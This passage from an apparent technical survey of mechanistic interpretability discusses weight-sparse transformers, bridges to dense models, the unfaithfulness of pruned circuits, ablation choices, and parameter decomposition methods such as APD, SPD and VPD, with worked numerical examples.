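An average is an odd way to count because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05 and a nested list with two has 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has also dropped to 0.05, so we would expect the model to close it with one bracket instead of two. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket, the average after 20 tokens is 0.10, and we would expect the model to produce two closing brackets instead of one.

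Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the full, unpruned model, and both worked. On long lists, the errors followed the value of the depth channel, as the mechanism implies. This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit predicted mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find it.

Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake on long lists. They probably average over the context too, but we can't tell from the mistake alone which heads do the averaging or whether the other steps are the same.

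The bracket circuit took more work to simplify. The diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. Gao and colleagues judged these redundant and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. The six channels in their description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task. They only partly understand the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

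### What a single weight does

A circuit describes what a weight does on one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can cover everything a weight is used for. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave the passages containing them to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a short Python function that picks out the tokens where the weight should matter.

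To score a rule, they keep the weight at zero except where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

Recovery is the fraction of lost performance regained when the weight is restored only where the rule applies, and the reverse score is the fraction regained when it is restored only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and a reverse score near 0. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, restoring the weight only where the token is "import" or "from" recovers 100% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers nothing. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its reverse score is at most 0.25, and it applies to no more than half of all tokens.

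The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rule passes on text that wasn't used to write the rule. The stricter test in the last column uses ten separate samples and requires a reliably high average score. Pythia-70m is a small, publicly available dense language model.

| Model | Weights at zero | Pass on one new sample | Pass the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' model | about 99% | 35% | 15% |
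| Drori's sparse model | about 98% | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | none | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | none | 5% | 0.4% |

Sparse models do better on both tests, and most of what looks readable in the dense models disappears when the text changes. The percentages are less certain, because using a different language model to write the rules moved them by up to 30 points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

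Most of the rules also test very local properties, such as whether the current token is a digit. None tracks a state such as being inside an open string, so weights that depend on one probably count as failures. A rule also identifies only when a weight matters, so a reader still has to work out what the weight contributes then.

### Building bridges to a dense model

The circuits described so far are in models that OpenAI trained for study. To learn about an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a new sparse model to match it block by block. They connect the two models with a bridge before every attention block and every MLP block, so a four-layer model has eight bridges. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back.

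The decoder is a linear map. The encoder is a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. Training lowers the sparse model's usual next-token loss plus three more terms. One term makes the activations match:

activation loss = Σ [ E( f_i(d_i), s_i ) + E( g_i(s_i), d_i ) ], summed over all bridges i.

Here d_i and s_i are the dense and sparse activations at bridge i, f_i is the encoder, g_i is the decoder and E is the squared error relative to the size of the target.

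A small error in the activations can still have a large effect on the output, so the other two terms come from mixed runs. In one, the dense model processes the text up to bridge i, the encoder converts its activations, and the sparse model computes the rest. The other starts in the sparse model and ends in the dense one. Both terms are KL divergences from the dense model's normal output, summed over all the bridges.

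Ideally, any mixture of dense and sparse blocks would give the right output. With eight blocks there are 256 mixtures, but Gao and colleagues train only on runs that switch models once. Even if every mixture worked perfectly, this would show only that whole blocks compute the same thing on this text, and the dense model could still use quite different neurons within a block to get the same result.

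### Steering the dense model

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges between two four-layer models by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense one. The bridged sparse model closes quotes with a circuit much like the one described above and has a channel for the type of quote just before its last attention layer.

Suppose this channel is +2 on a double-quoted string and −2 on the matching single-quoted string, a difference of −4. The bridge assigns the channel a direction in the dense model's activations, and the experimenter adds −4 times that direction, after adjusting for the different scales of the two models. A steering strength between 0 and 1 multiplies the change, so a strength of 0.5 adds −2 times the direction.

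As the strength increased, the dense model became much more likely to close the double-quoted string with a single quote. The second experiment used lines of code ending in "True", where the next token should be a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". One channel in a second sparse model is strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except". When Gao and colleagues gave the dense model a "return" line and steered this channel towards its value on a "while" line, a colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker.

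These results show that the sparse channels correspond to directions that influence the dense model's answer, but not which dense neurons and heads write to those directions or read from them, so they don't identify a circuit in the dense model. A researcher could also steer the dense model without a sparse one, by using the difference between the dense model's own activations on the two prompts. A more demanding test would keep only the sparse circuit's channels, pass those through the bridges and check whether the dense model could still close strings. Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary and describe the edit in the second experiment as partial.

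They also suggest comparing bridged pairs to study superposition. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made a related comparison in the other direction, starting with a small model trained on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time. They then trained a dense MLP to copy one of these layers, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original ones. The ratio in an ordinary dense model could be very different, but this one gives an idea of how much mixing a bridge has to undo.

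### The cost of sparse weights

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times more computation than a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run, even though few of its weights are nonzero. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered at random don't form solid blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply these blocks manage about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Either the fast units spend nearly all their time multiplying by zero, or the work has to go to the slower ones.

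Training is inefficient in other ways too. The gradient calculation and the optimiser's running averages cover all the weights, including those at zero, and the model is far denser than its final form for much of training. Gao and colleagues think the software could be improved, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring to move each weight separately.

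Gao and colleagues have also not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both this limit and the cost as open difficulties. When they announced the work, Gao and colleagues said their main aim was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). They doubt that anyone will train a frontier model this way.

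For frontier models, the paper proposes a bridged sparse model that covers only a narrow set of important inputs, such as those where a model might deceive its users or refuse a request. It would not have to reproduce everything else the dense model can do, so it should need much less compute. The paper does not test this proposal. The open question from the steering experiments would also remain, because the sparse model could match the dense model well on those inputs even if the dense model computes its outputs differently.

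### Starting from a trained model

Other researchers have tried to avoid most of the computation by starting from a dense model that is already trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that continues training until each head attends to fewer tokens. The model's pretraining loss stays the same, and the circuits for its tasks use fewer heads and edges. But the method makes only the attention patterns sparse, and the weights remain dense.

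Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on the weights. They replace a dense matrix W with a product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ A · B.

A row of new units lies between A and B. Each unit's weights in A connect it to a few inputs, and its weights in B connect it to a few outputs. These units become the nodes of the circuit. The method chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of real activations, and does not need to train a second network.

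Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way gave a loss of 3.90. Yan and colleagues then trained the nonzero values on ordinary text, leaving the zeros in place, and the loss fell to 3.44. For comparison, they trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with the same 26.8 million nonzero weights. It reached a loss of 3.45 but took 2.9 billion tokens to train, while the decomposition used 21 million.

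The decomposed model's circuits did at least as well as those of the model trained from scratch. The two models needed similar numbers of edges on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On IOI and a task about Python documentation, ablating the decomposed model's circuits lowered its performance, while ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch had almost no harmful effect or even improved performance.

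About 68% of the weights are zero in this comparison, so it gives little evidence about the drawbacks of reaching the 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. The extra training may also move the decomposed model away from the computation it is supposed to explain, because that training rewards correct next-token predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

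## Small, accurate circuits that the model does not use

Removing part of a network can eliminate interference as well as useful computation. A search that rewards low loss and few parts can therefore remove the parts that would spoil the answer, until a few others can produce it by themselves. The resulting circuit is small and accurate, but the full model may get its answer in another way.

### Three paths that cancel

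Suppose three paths in a model affect the score gap between the right closing quote and the wrong one. One adds 1, one adds 4 and one subtracts 4, so the full model has a gap of 1. If these two tokens are the only options, the model gives the right quote a probability of 73%, and its loss is 0.31.

Keeping only the +4 path raises the probability to 98% and lowers the loss to 0.02. Keeping only the +1 path leaves the loss at 0.31, above the target of 0.15 that Gao and colleagues set. Training a mask on the task loss will therefore select the +4 path, even though the −4 path always cancels it in the full model. Adding the −4 path back to the selected circuit lowers the gap to 0, which gives both answers equal probability.

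A KL target handles this case better, because the +1 path matches the full model's 73% exactly and the +4 path does not. But it fails on a slightly larger example. If we split the +1 path into ten paths that add 0.1 each, and include two more paths of +5 and −5, the full model's gap is still 1. The +5 and −4 paths also sum to 1, so a circuit of just those two matches the output perfectly and is much smaller than the circuit of ten small paths.

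All these circuits pass the usual test, which checks the output only with everything else removed. A stronger test requires the output to stay about the same whichever removed parts are restored. In the example with three paths, if the circuit contains only the +4 path, we can restore nothing, the +1 path, the −4 path, or both. The gaps are then 4, 5, 0 and 1, so the circuit clearly fails.

The stronger test also rejects the +1 path on its own, since restoring only the +4 path gives a gap of 5 and restoring only the −4 path gives −3. It accepts only all three paths together. This is reasonable if the two large paths are separate parts that might stop cancelling on other inputs. If a researcher has good evidence that they always cancel, the researcher can group them into one node with no net effect, and the +1 path then passes.

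If a circuit leaves out 1,000 parts, those parts have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, which is too many to test. Researchers can only sample the subsets or search for the most damaging ones, as some versions of parameter decomposition do during training.

### Masks on random weights

Choosing what to remove can create a working network where there was none. Drori, in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, points to earlier experiments in which masking parts of networks with random weights made them perform well on vision tasks. Those networks had not learned anything, so the search for a mask could not have found a mechanism they already used.

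This is possible because even a few weights can be combined in many ways. Say a neuron needs a total input of 0.73 and has 20 incoming weights, drawn at random between −1 and 1. There are about a million ways to choose which weights to keep. The sums of the kept weights mostly lie between −5 and 5, so at least one sum will almost certainly be within 0.001 of 0.73.

One commenter on Drori's post objected that finding a usable screw in a large enough pile of scrap metal doesn't mean we can learn nothing from real screws. The objection is fair, since the random networks don't show that circuits from trained models are false. But they do show that a low loss is weak evidence that a circuit is real. The commenter also thought the result was the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that random networks contain subnetworks that train well by themselves. Drori replied that the experiments left the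 subnetworks' weights at their random values.

### A replication of the weight-sparse results

Drori trained weight-sparse transformers on simple stories. He pruned them much as Gao and colleagues had, but set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their mean activations. The circuits looked readable, and Drori then checked whether the full models used them.

In one task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and should continue with "she". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the target was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of only about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or about 95% probability on the target word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is some evidence that pruning picks up what the model has learned, but 30 nodes is still alarmingly few for a rule that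 the model has no reason to have learned.

A circuit for the real pronoun task also lacked an important step, because it contained value channels from one attention head but none of the head's query or key channels. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, it spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still works because its value channels are active almost only on names, so little else contributes to the average. A reader of this circuit would wrongly conclude that the head does not need to attend to the name in particular, which is a large part of what it does in the full model.

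Some nodes had different roles before and after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. Pruning doesn't change a node's weights, but it changes the node's inputs, which can change what the node responds to.

### One hundred pruning runs

Drori also used a simplified name task, with prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could find the answer either by choosing the pronoun for the first name or by choosing the opposite of the pronoun for the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender.

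The model with 3,072 channels gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, counting only "him" and "her". Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had captured only the second rule.

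The prompts are part of the problem, because no score calculated on them can distinguish the two rules. The model may use the second rule a little, which would explain the drop from 89% to 81%. But a model that relied on it alone would get nearly every same-gender prompt wrong. Including same-gender prompts in the search would fix this problem, but researchers usually don't know in advance which rules their prompts fail to separate.

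Pruning can also lower the loss through layer normalisation. Before the final output, a transformer divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose ten nodes each write 0.5 in the direction of the right answer and the stream has a size of 10. After division, their combined signal is 5/10, or 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes and the stream shrinks to a size of 1, that node alone produces the same signal of 0.5.

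Drori blocked this by freezing the divisor at its value in the full model, and the circuits needed to reach a given loss became much larger. In the model with 3,072 channels, these circuits also did better on same-gender prompts, but in a model with 1,024 channels they did worse, which Drori found surprising. One possible reason is that Drori tuned the search settings once for each case and used them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice would have affected every run.

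### Pruning or sparse training?

Drori blames the pruning method for these failures and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is a good idea. Using zeros may have made the problem worse. Drori chose them because they gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but later suggested that means might have been more faithful, though they would have added around 100 nodes to the pronoun circuit. Gao and colleagues used means, so their circuits may have fewer of these faults. They also used their bracket circuit to correctly predict mistakes by the full model, a test that Drori did not apply to most of his circuits.

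It is harder to say what a better search should optimise. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated alone, and found that the circuits missed many of the top 20. But the missing nodes often had activations with no clear meaning and may only keep the rest of the network in its normal range, so Drori doubted that this ranking was the right measure.

A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar failures. The commenter wrote that in a very large graph, very few nodes can produce almost any result if the ablations are chosen so that their effects cancel in the right way. The commenter suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets, which would also remove the need to freeze layer normalisation. But an unrestricted adversary can also break a faithful circuit, by adding up small random effects from the removed parts. The commenter's group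 therefore makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

### Zero, mean or interchange

Researchers also disagree about what should replace the removed parts. Setting a part's output to zero or to its mean can give it a value it never takes in normal use. An interchange avoids this by using the part's output from another input, but that output can be evidence for a different answer.

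Miller, Chughtai and Saunders give an example in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, where the task is to name which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced everything in the model with means, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used interchanges, it was never right, because the twin prompt always named an athlete from another sport. A circuit tested with interchanges has to overcome this push towards a wrong answer.

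Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They retested the hand-made IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of the score gap in Wang and colleagues' test. That test ablated nodes outside the circuit at particular token positions, replacing them with means. Ablating edges instead raised the typical score to well over 100%, although edges match Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit more closely. Interchanges gave lower scores than means, and ablating at every token position lowered the scores further. Calculating the means from more prompts raised the scores.

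The score also depends on whether we average the gaps before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has score gaps of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 0.5. Averaging the gaps first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average to about 288%. In the IOI test, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely among more typical prompts, so a circuit can have a good average even if it is far too strong on some prompts and too weak on others.

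Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task, and they found the same in small networks whose circuits were known. On the name task, zero ablation requires the circuit to include the parts that detect that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences supplies that information, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Some disagreements about circuits are therefore disagreements about which of these tasks to explain. But defining the task precisely doesn't solve the problem of cancellation, because a circuit can pass any one of these tests by leaving out the parts that would have counteracted it.

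### Counting every circuit in a small network

Many circuits can pass the same test, even when the task and the ablation are fixed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this a problem of identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a statistical term for whether the data allow only one answer. They trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

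Each circuit also had many possible interpretations. For example, a neuron might take the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 when the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The neuron computes OR if we count any value above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Later neurons have to fit the chosen interpretation, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations they found rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, probably because fewer parts of the network were left unused. In a larger network that separated handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

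Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. XOR is an extreme case because its two binary inputs have only four combinations, so the outputs rule out few explanations. A language task with thousands of prompts rules out more, but a language model also has far more candidate circuits.

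### Different circuits in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 small by penalising overlap. After finding the 1,158-edge sheaf for the name task described earlier, they ran DiscoGP again with an extra term in the loss:

overlap penalty = (λ / N) · Σ sigmoid(l_e), summed over the edges e in the first sheaf.

Here N is the number of edges in the whole graph, and l_e is the trained number that determines whether edge e stays. The term penalizes reusing an edge from the first sheaf.

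The second sheaf had 1,289 edges and was just as accurate. It shared 96 edges with the first, or 4.1% of the edges in the two combined. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On their other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and every sheaf was at least 91% accurate.

The sheaves also differed without the penalty, so the penalty is not the only cause. Across 20 runs from different random starts, they used 6,560 edges in total, and only 20 of these appeared in every sheaf. Requiring all 20 runs to agree is a strict test, because even if each run had an 80% chance of keeping a useful edge, that edge would appear in all 20 only about 1% of the time. But the average edge appeared in just three runs, so the sheaves were very different.

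Chen and colleagues explain this much as we explained masks on random weights. Near a given input, the score gap is roughly a sum of contributions from separate edges. A large graph has so many subsets of edges that many have nearly the same sum, and small differences don't change which name scores higher. They conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task and that these are active in normal use.

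The sum explains why many subsets give the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses each of them. The network without the first sheaf still contains 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges, yet it gives the right name only 46% of the time. Either the missing 96 edges are essential, or edges outside the second sheaf interfere with it when they are present. DiscoGP's loss favours sheaves whose removal ruins performance on the task, which may lead the search to leave such interference behind. In either case, the second sheaf doesn't act as an independent mechanism inside the model.

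### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues also found a sheaf for the name task with only three edges. They searched the edges that many sheaves shared for the smallest set that still worked. The resulting sheaf runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. It gives the right name 86.7% of the time.

Its number suggests that this head is one that Wang and colleagues classed as a negative name mover, which lowers the right name's score in the full model. The sheaf has no query or key edges, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, it will lower the repeated name's score about twice as much as the right name's, because the repeated name appears twice. This would explain how the sheaf gets the right answer from a head that normally makes that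 answer less likely, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

The three edges form a single chain, so removing any one of them breaks it. When Chen and colleagues removed any one edge from the otherwise intact model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, so the model doesn't need this chain to do the task. Removing any two of the edges lowered accuracy to about 31%. The chain alone can't explain that drop, because removing one edge had already broken it.

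How much circuits differ also depends on the target. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning on the name task with a task loss, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6%. With the KL divergence, the lowest overlap was 34%. They attribute the difference to edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the name. Another possible reason is that a stricter target leaves fewer false circuits for the search to find.

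### Reading many circuits as one mechanism

Circuits can also look different because a search found different pieces of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence of words, sees the first five again, and must continue with the word that followed them the first time. The rule is the same for every word, but four sets of prompts each used words from a different frequency band, from rare to common. A fifth set sampled words according to their natural frequency.

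They ran ACDC three times on each set of prompts in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which might suggest that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

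To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one of them. They measured how much this raised accuracy on the band where ACDC had found the extra edges and on the other bands. The last column of the table gives the gain on the other bands as a share of the gain on the band where the edges were found.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain carried over to other bands |
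|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

The edges that looked specific to one band helped nearly as much on the others. Only 1% or 2% of them appeared in all three runs for their band, so most were probably accidents of the search. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues got consistent results from interchange interventions. When they replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value on another prompt, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in these models. The rate was almost the same whether or not the other prompt came from the same band.

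They also checked that their method could detect two mechanisms when a model had two. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from a memorised table after another. In six of the ten models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup relied on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and circuits for different rules by 21%. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

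This makes one shared mechanism a better explanation than four separate ones for the copying task. When several routes can replace each other, ACDC keeps only some of them, and small differences in the prompts can change which ones. But Bayat Makou and colleagues did not establish whether the model has several complete routes or one mechanism with some interchangeable parts. Testing this would require removing several circuits together. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so it could miss bands that use the same edge at different positions.

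The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues also depend on which edges a test leaves in place. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit, even edges that the search rejected. For the edges common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only those edges. In Pythia-1.4b, it made a badly incomplete circuit look almost perfect. The team therefore recommends testing only the chosen edges, running the search several times and keeping the edges found in most runs.

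This advice may work less well for searches like DiscoGP, whose 20 sheaves for the name task had few edges in common. Many more subsets could satisfy DiscoGP's target than ACDC's. DiscoGP mainly had to get the right name with everything outside the subset set to zero, while ACDC had to match the full model's whole output with activations from other inputs replacing those on the removed edges. When runs disagree that much, a majority vote may leave too few edges to form a working circuit, and the disagreement is also a sign that the target is too weak.

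## Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition has a more demanding target than the searches described so far. The decomposed network has to match the original model's whole output across the full range of its training data, even when large parts of the decomposed network are missing. The method also splits the weights themselves into new pieces, rather than using heads or neurons as its parts, and training determines what each piece contains.

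This can only work if a network leaves some of its machinery unused on any given input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across several layers, but the amounts to subtract from the weights to erase the fact form a single vector, with one entry per weight. Subtracting this vector should change the output on text about the sky and make no difference on other text.

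### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sets out four requirements for the pieces:

- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- On that input, removing any combination of the other pieces, fully or partly, leaves the output about the same.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

The pieces have to add up to the network's weights, because otherwise they could form a new network that only imitates the original. Each piece also has to be simple, or the whole network could count as a single piece.

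Allowing any combination of removals rules out a split that is just a table of answers. Suppose we make up a piece for each training text that gives the right output on that text, and one more piece that makes them all sum to the original weights. Each text then needs only one piece, so the split would pass a test that removes all the other pieces together. It fails when we put some of them back, because the pieces made for other texts ruin the output.

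In the first section's example of three features in two neurons, the weights that write the features form a matrix with one column per feature. Its first row is (1, −0.5, −0.5) and its second is (0, 0.87, −0.87). The right split has three pieces, each with one of the columns and zeros elsewhere. When only f1 is present, the other two columns multiply zeros, so we can remove either or both without changing the output. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, can't find these three pieces because it never returns more pieces than the matrix has rows, and this matrix has two.

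### APD and its toy networks

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. It works as follows:

1. Create a fixed number of components, each as large as the network's full set of weights, and train their sum to match the original weights.
2. On each input, use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output.
3. Run the network with only the k components that have the largest estimates, and train them to give the original output.
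4. Penalise these components for using more directions or layers than they need.

They tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The simplest were superposition networks like the one above, with 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 features in 10. APD found a component for each feature, pointing in almost exactly the right direction but about 10% too small.

A harder network has 100 inputs and must return x + max(0, x) for each of them, using only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation. Each neuron has to help with several of the 100 functions, so the functions can't be separated by listing the neurons each one uses. APD found a component for each function that used much the same neurons as the original network did. As a check, Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at a time. The error rose only a little unless they removed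 the components for the active inputs, in which case it rose a lot.

Some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them made the network's output worse when that function's input was active. This happened more often in another network, which had its 50 neurons spread over two layers. APD still found components that covered both layers, which a search within single layers would have missed.

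### Random removal instead of gradients

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) lists three faults in APD. APD needs a great deal of memory because every component is as large as the network. It works only for a narrow range of k, the number of active components, and nobody knows this number in advance for a real model. It also relies on gradients, which can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of removing a part, as the flat slope did in the earlier EAP example.

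Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-1 subcomponents. A subcomponent of a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes 2,000 numbers to store, compared with a million for the whole matrix. SPD also replaces k and the gradient estimates with causal importance, a learned number from 0 to 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Training removes a random amount of each low-importance subcomponent and checks that the output stays the same.

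The table compares the two methods on the superposition networks. The direction score measures how well the pieces line up with the true columns, and the size score is the ratio of their lengths. A perfect result is 1 for both.

| Toy network | APD direction | APD size | SPD direction | SPD size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

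Bushnaq and colleagues then added a layer to these networks that passes the hidden values on unchanged. This tests whether a method would keep dividing such a layer into narrower pieces, one for each kind of input. In the smaller network, SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix. It used five for the features and two for the extra layer, which is the right number, and left the rest near zero. APD failed on this network.

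The two methods gave different results for part of the compressed computation network. Both found 100 separate pieces in the weights leading into the neurons. In the weights leading out, APD found about 100 pieces, while SPD found 50 that the network nearly always needs together and that therefore count as one large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k. But they did not know beforehand which answer to expect, so this part of the test is weaker than the rest.

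SPD also decomposed a three-layer network with 102 functions and 51 neurons, where APD had struggled with anything beyond two layers. The results for the two- and three-layer networks depended on the random starting point. SPD also has its own setting to tune, the strength of the penalty on causal importance. Several subcomponents shared one function when the penalty was too weak, while the large output mechanism broke up and the error rose when it was too strong.

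Later work applied SPD to a toy transformer that had learned induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by finding where the current token last appeared and copying what came next. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the decomposition identified the attention heads responsible. The same study also decomposed one layer of GPT-2 small, but it did not check whether the most damaging choice of removals would change the output, so we can't tell how faithful those components are.

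Local loss landscape decomposition, another method from 2025, also looks for low-rank directions in the weights. It finds them from gradients of the output and does not remove anything during training.

### VPD

A team from the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere developed the next version, VPD, in a paper dated April 2026. The name stands for "adversarial parameter decomposition", with the V taken from the middle of the first word. It writes each weight matrix W as

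W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ, summed over the subcomponents c.

V_c is the direction the subcomponent reads from, and U_c is the direction it writes to. In the three-feature network, the subcomponent for f2 has V = (0, 1, 0), which picks out the second input, and U = (−0.5, 0.87), which is that feature's column in the weight matrix. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition. The remainder component Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the subcomponents, so adding it to them gives the original matrix exactly.

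A separate network reads the original model's activations and predicts the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every token. Each subcomponent then gets a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r, where r is between 0 and 1,

and the model runs with the masked weights

W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ.

The mask can take any value from g to 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays whole, and one with g = 0 can be kept, partly removed or removed completely. In the second section's methods, the trained number was the mask itself, but here it is only the mask's lower limit. The remainder always has g = 0, so the model has to work no matter how much of it is kept.

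Two losses compare the masked model with the original:

stochastic loss = average of D( f(x | W) ‖ f(x | W′) ), with each r drawn at random

adversarial loss = the largest value of the same average over all choices of r.

Here f(x | W) is the model's output on text x with weights W, and D is the KL divergence. Nobody can compute the largest value exactly, so a second optimiser adjusts r to raise the divergence while the main one adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network to lower it.

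### Why the adversary makes the test stricter

Removing all the unneeded subcomponents together tests only one setting, r = 0 for all of them. Two subcomponents that cancel, like the +4 and −4 paths in the previous section, would pass this test. The adversarial loss also covers removing only one of them, so VPD has to give both a high causal importance.

Random masks would often expose a pair as large as this, but they can miss many small effects. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each change the gap by 0.1, half of them raising it and half lowering it. Random masks typically move the gap by about 0.3, while an adversary that keeps all the subcomponents that raise it and removes all those that lower it moves it by 5. The team found that decompositions trained without an adversary looked sound under random masks but did worse than random guessing under adversarial ones.

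This is a real flaw only if the signs are the same on most inputs, so when the team evaluates a decomposition, the adversary has to use one set of choices for a whole batch. In training, the adversary keeps its choices from one batch to the next and adjusts them for only three steps on each.

### Few pieces, and simple ones

These losses alone would allow VPD to set every g to 1, so two further losses push the values down:

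importance loss = (1/N) Σ gᵖ

frequency loss = (1/N) Σ gᵖ · log₂(1 + F_c).

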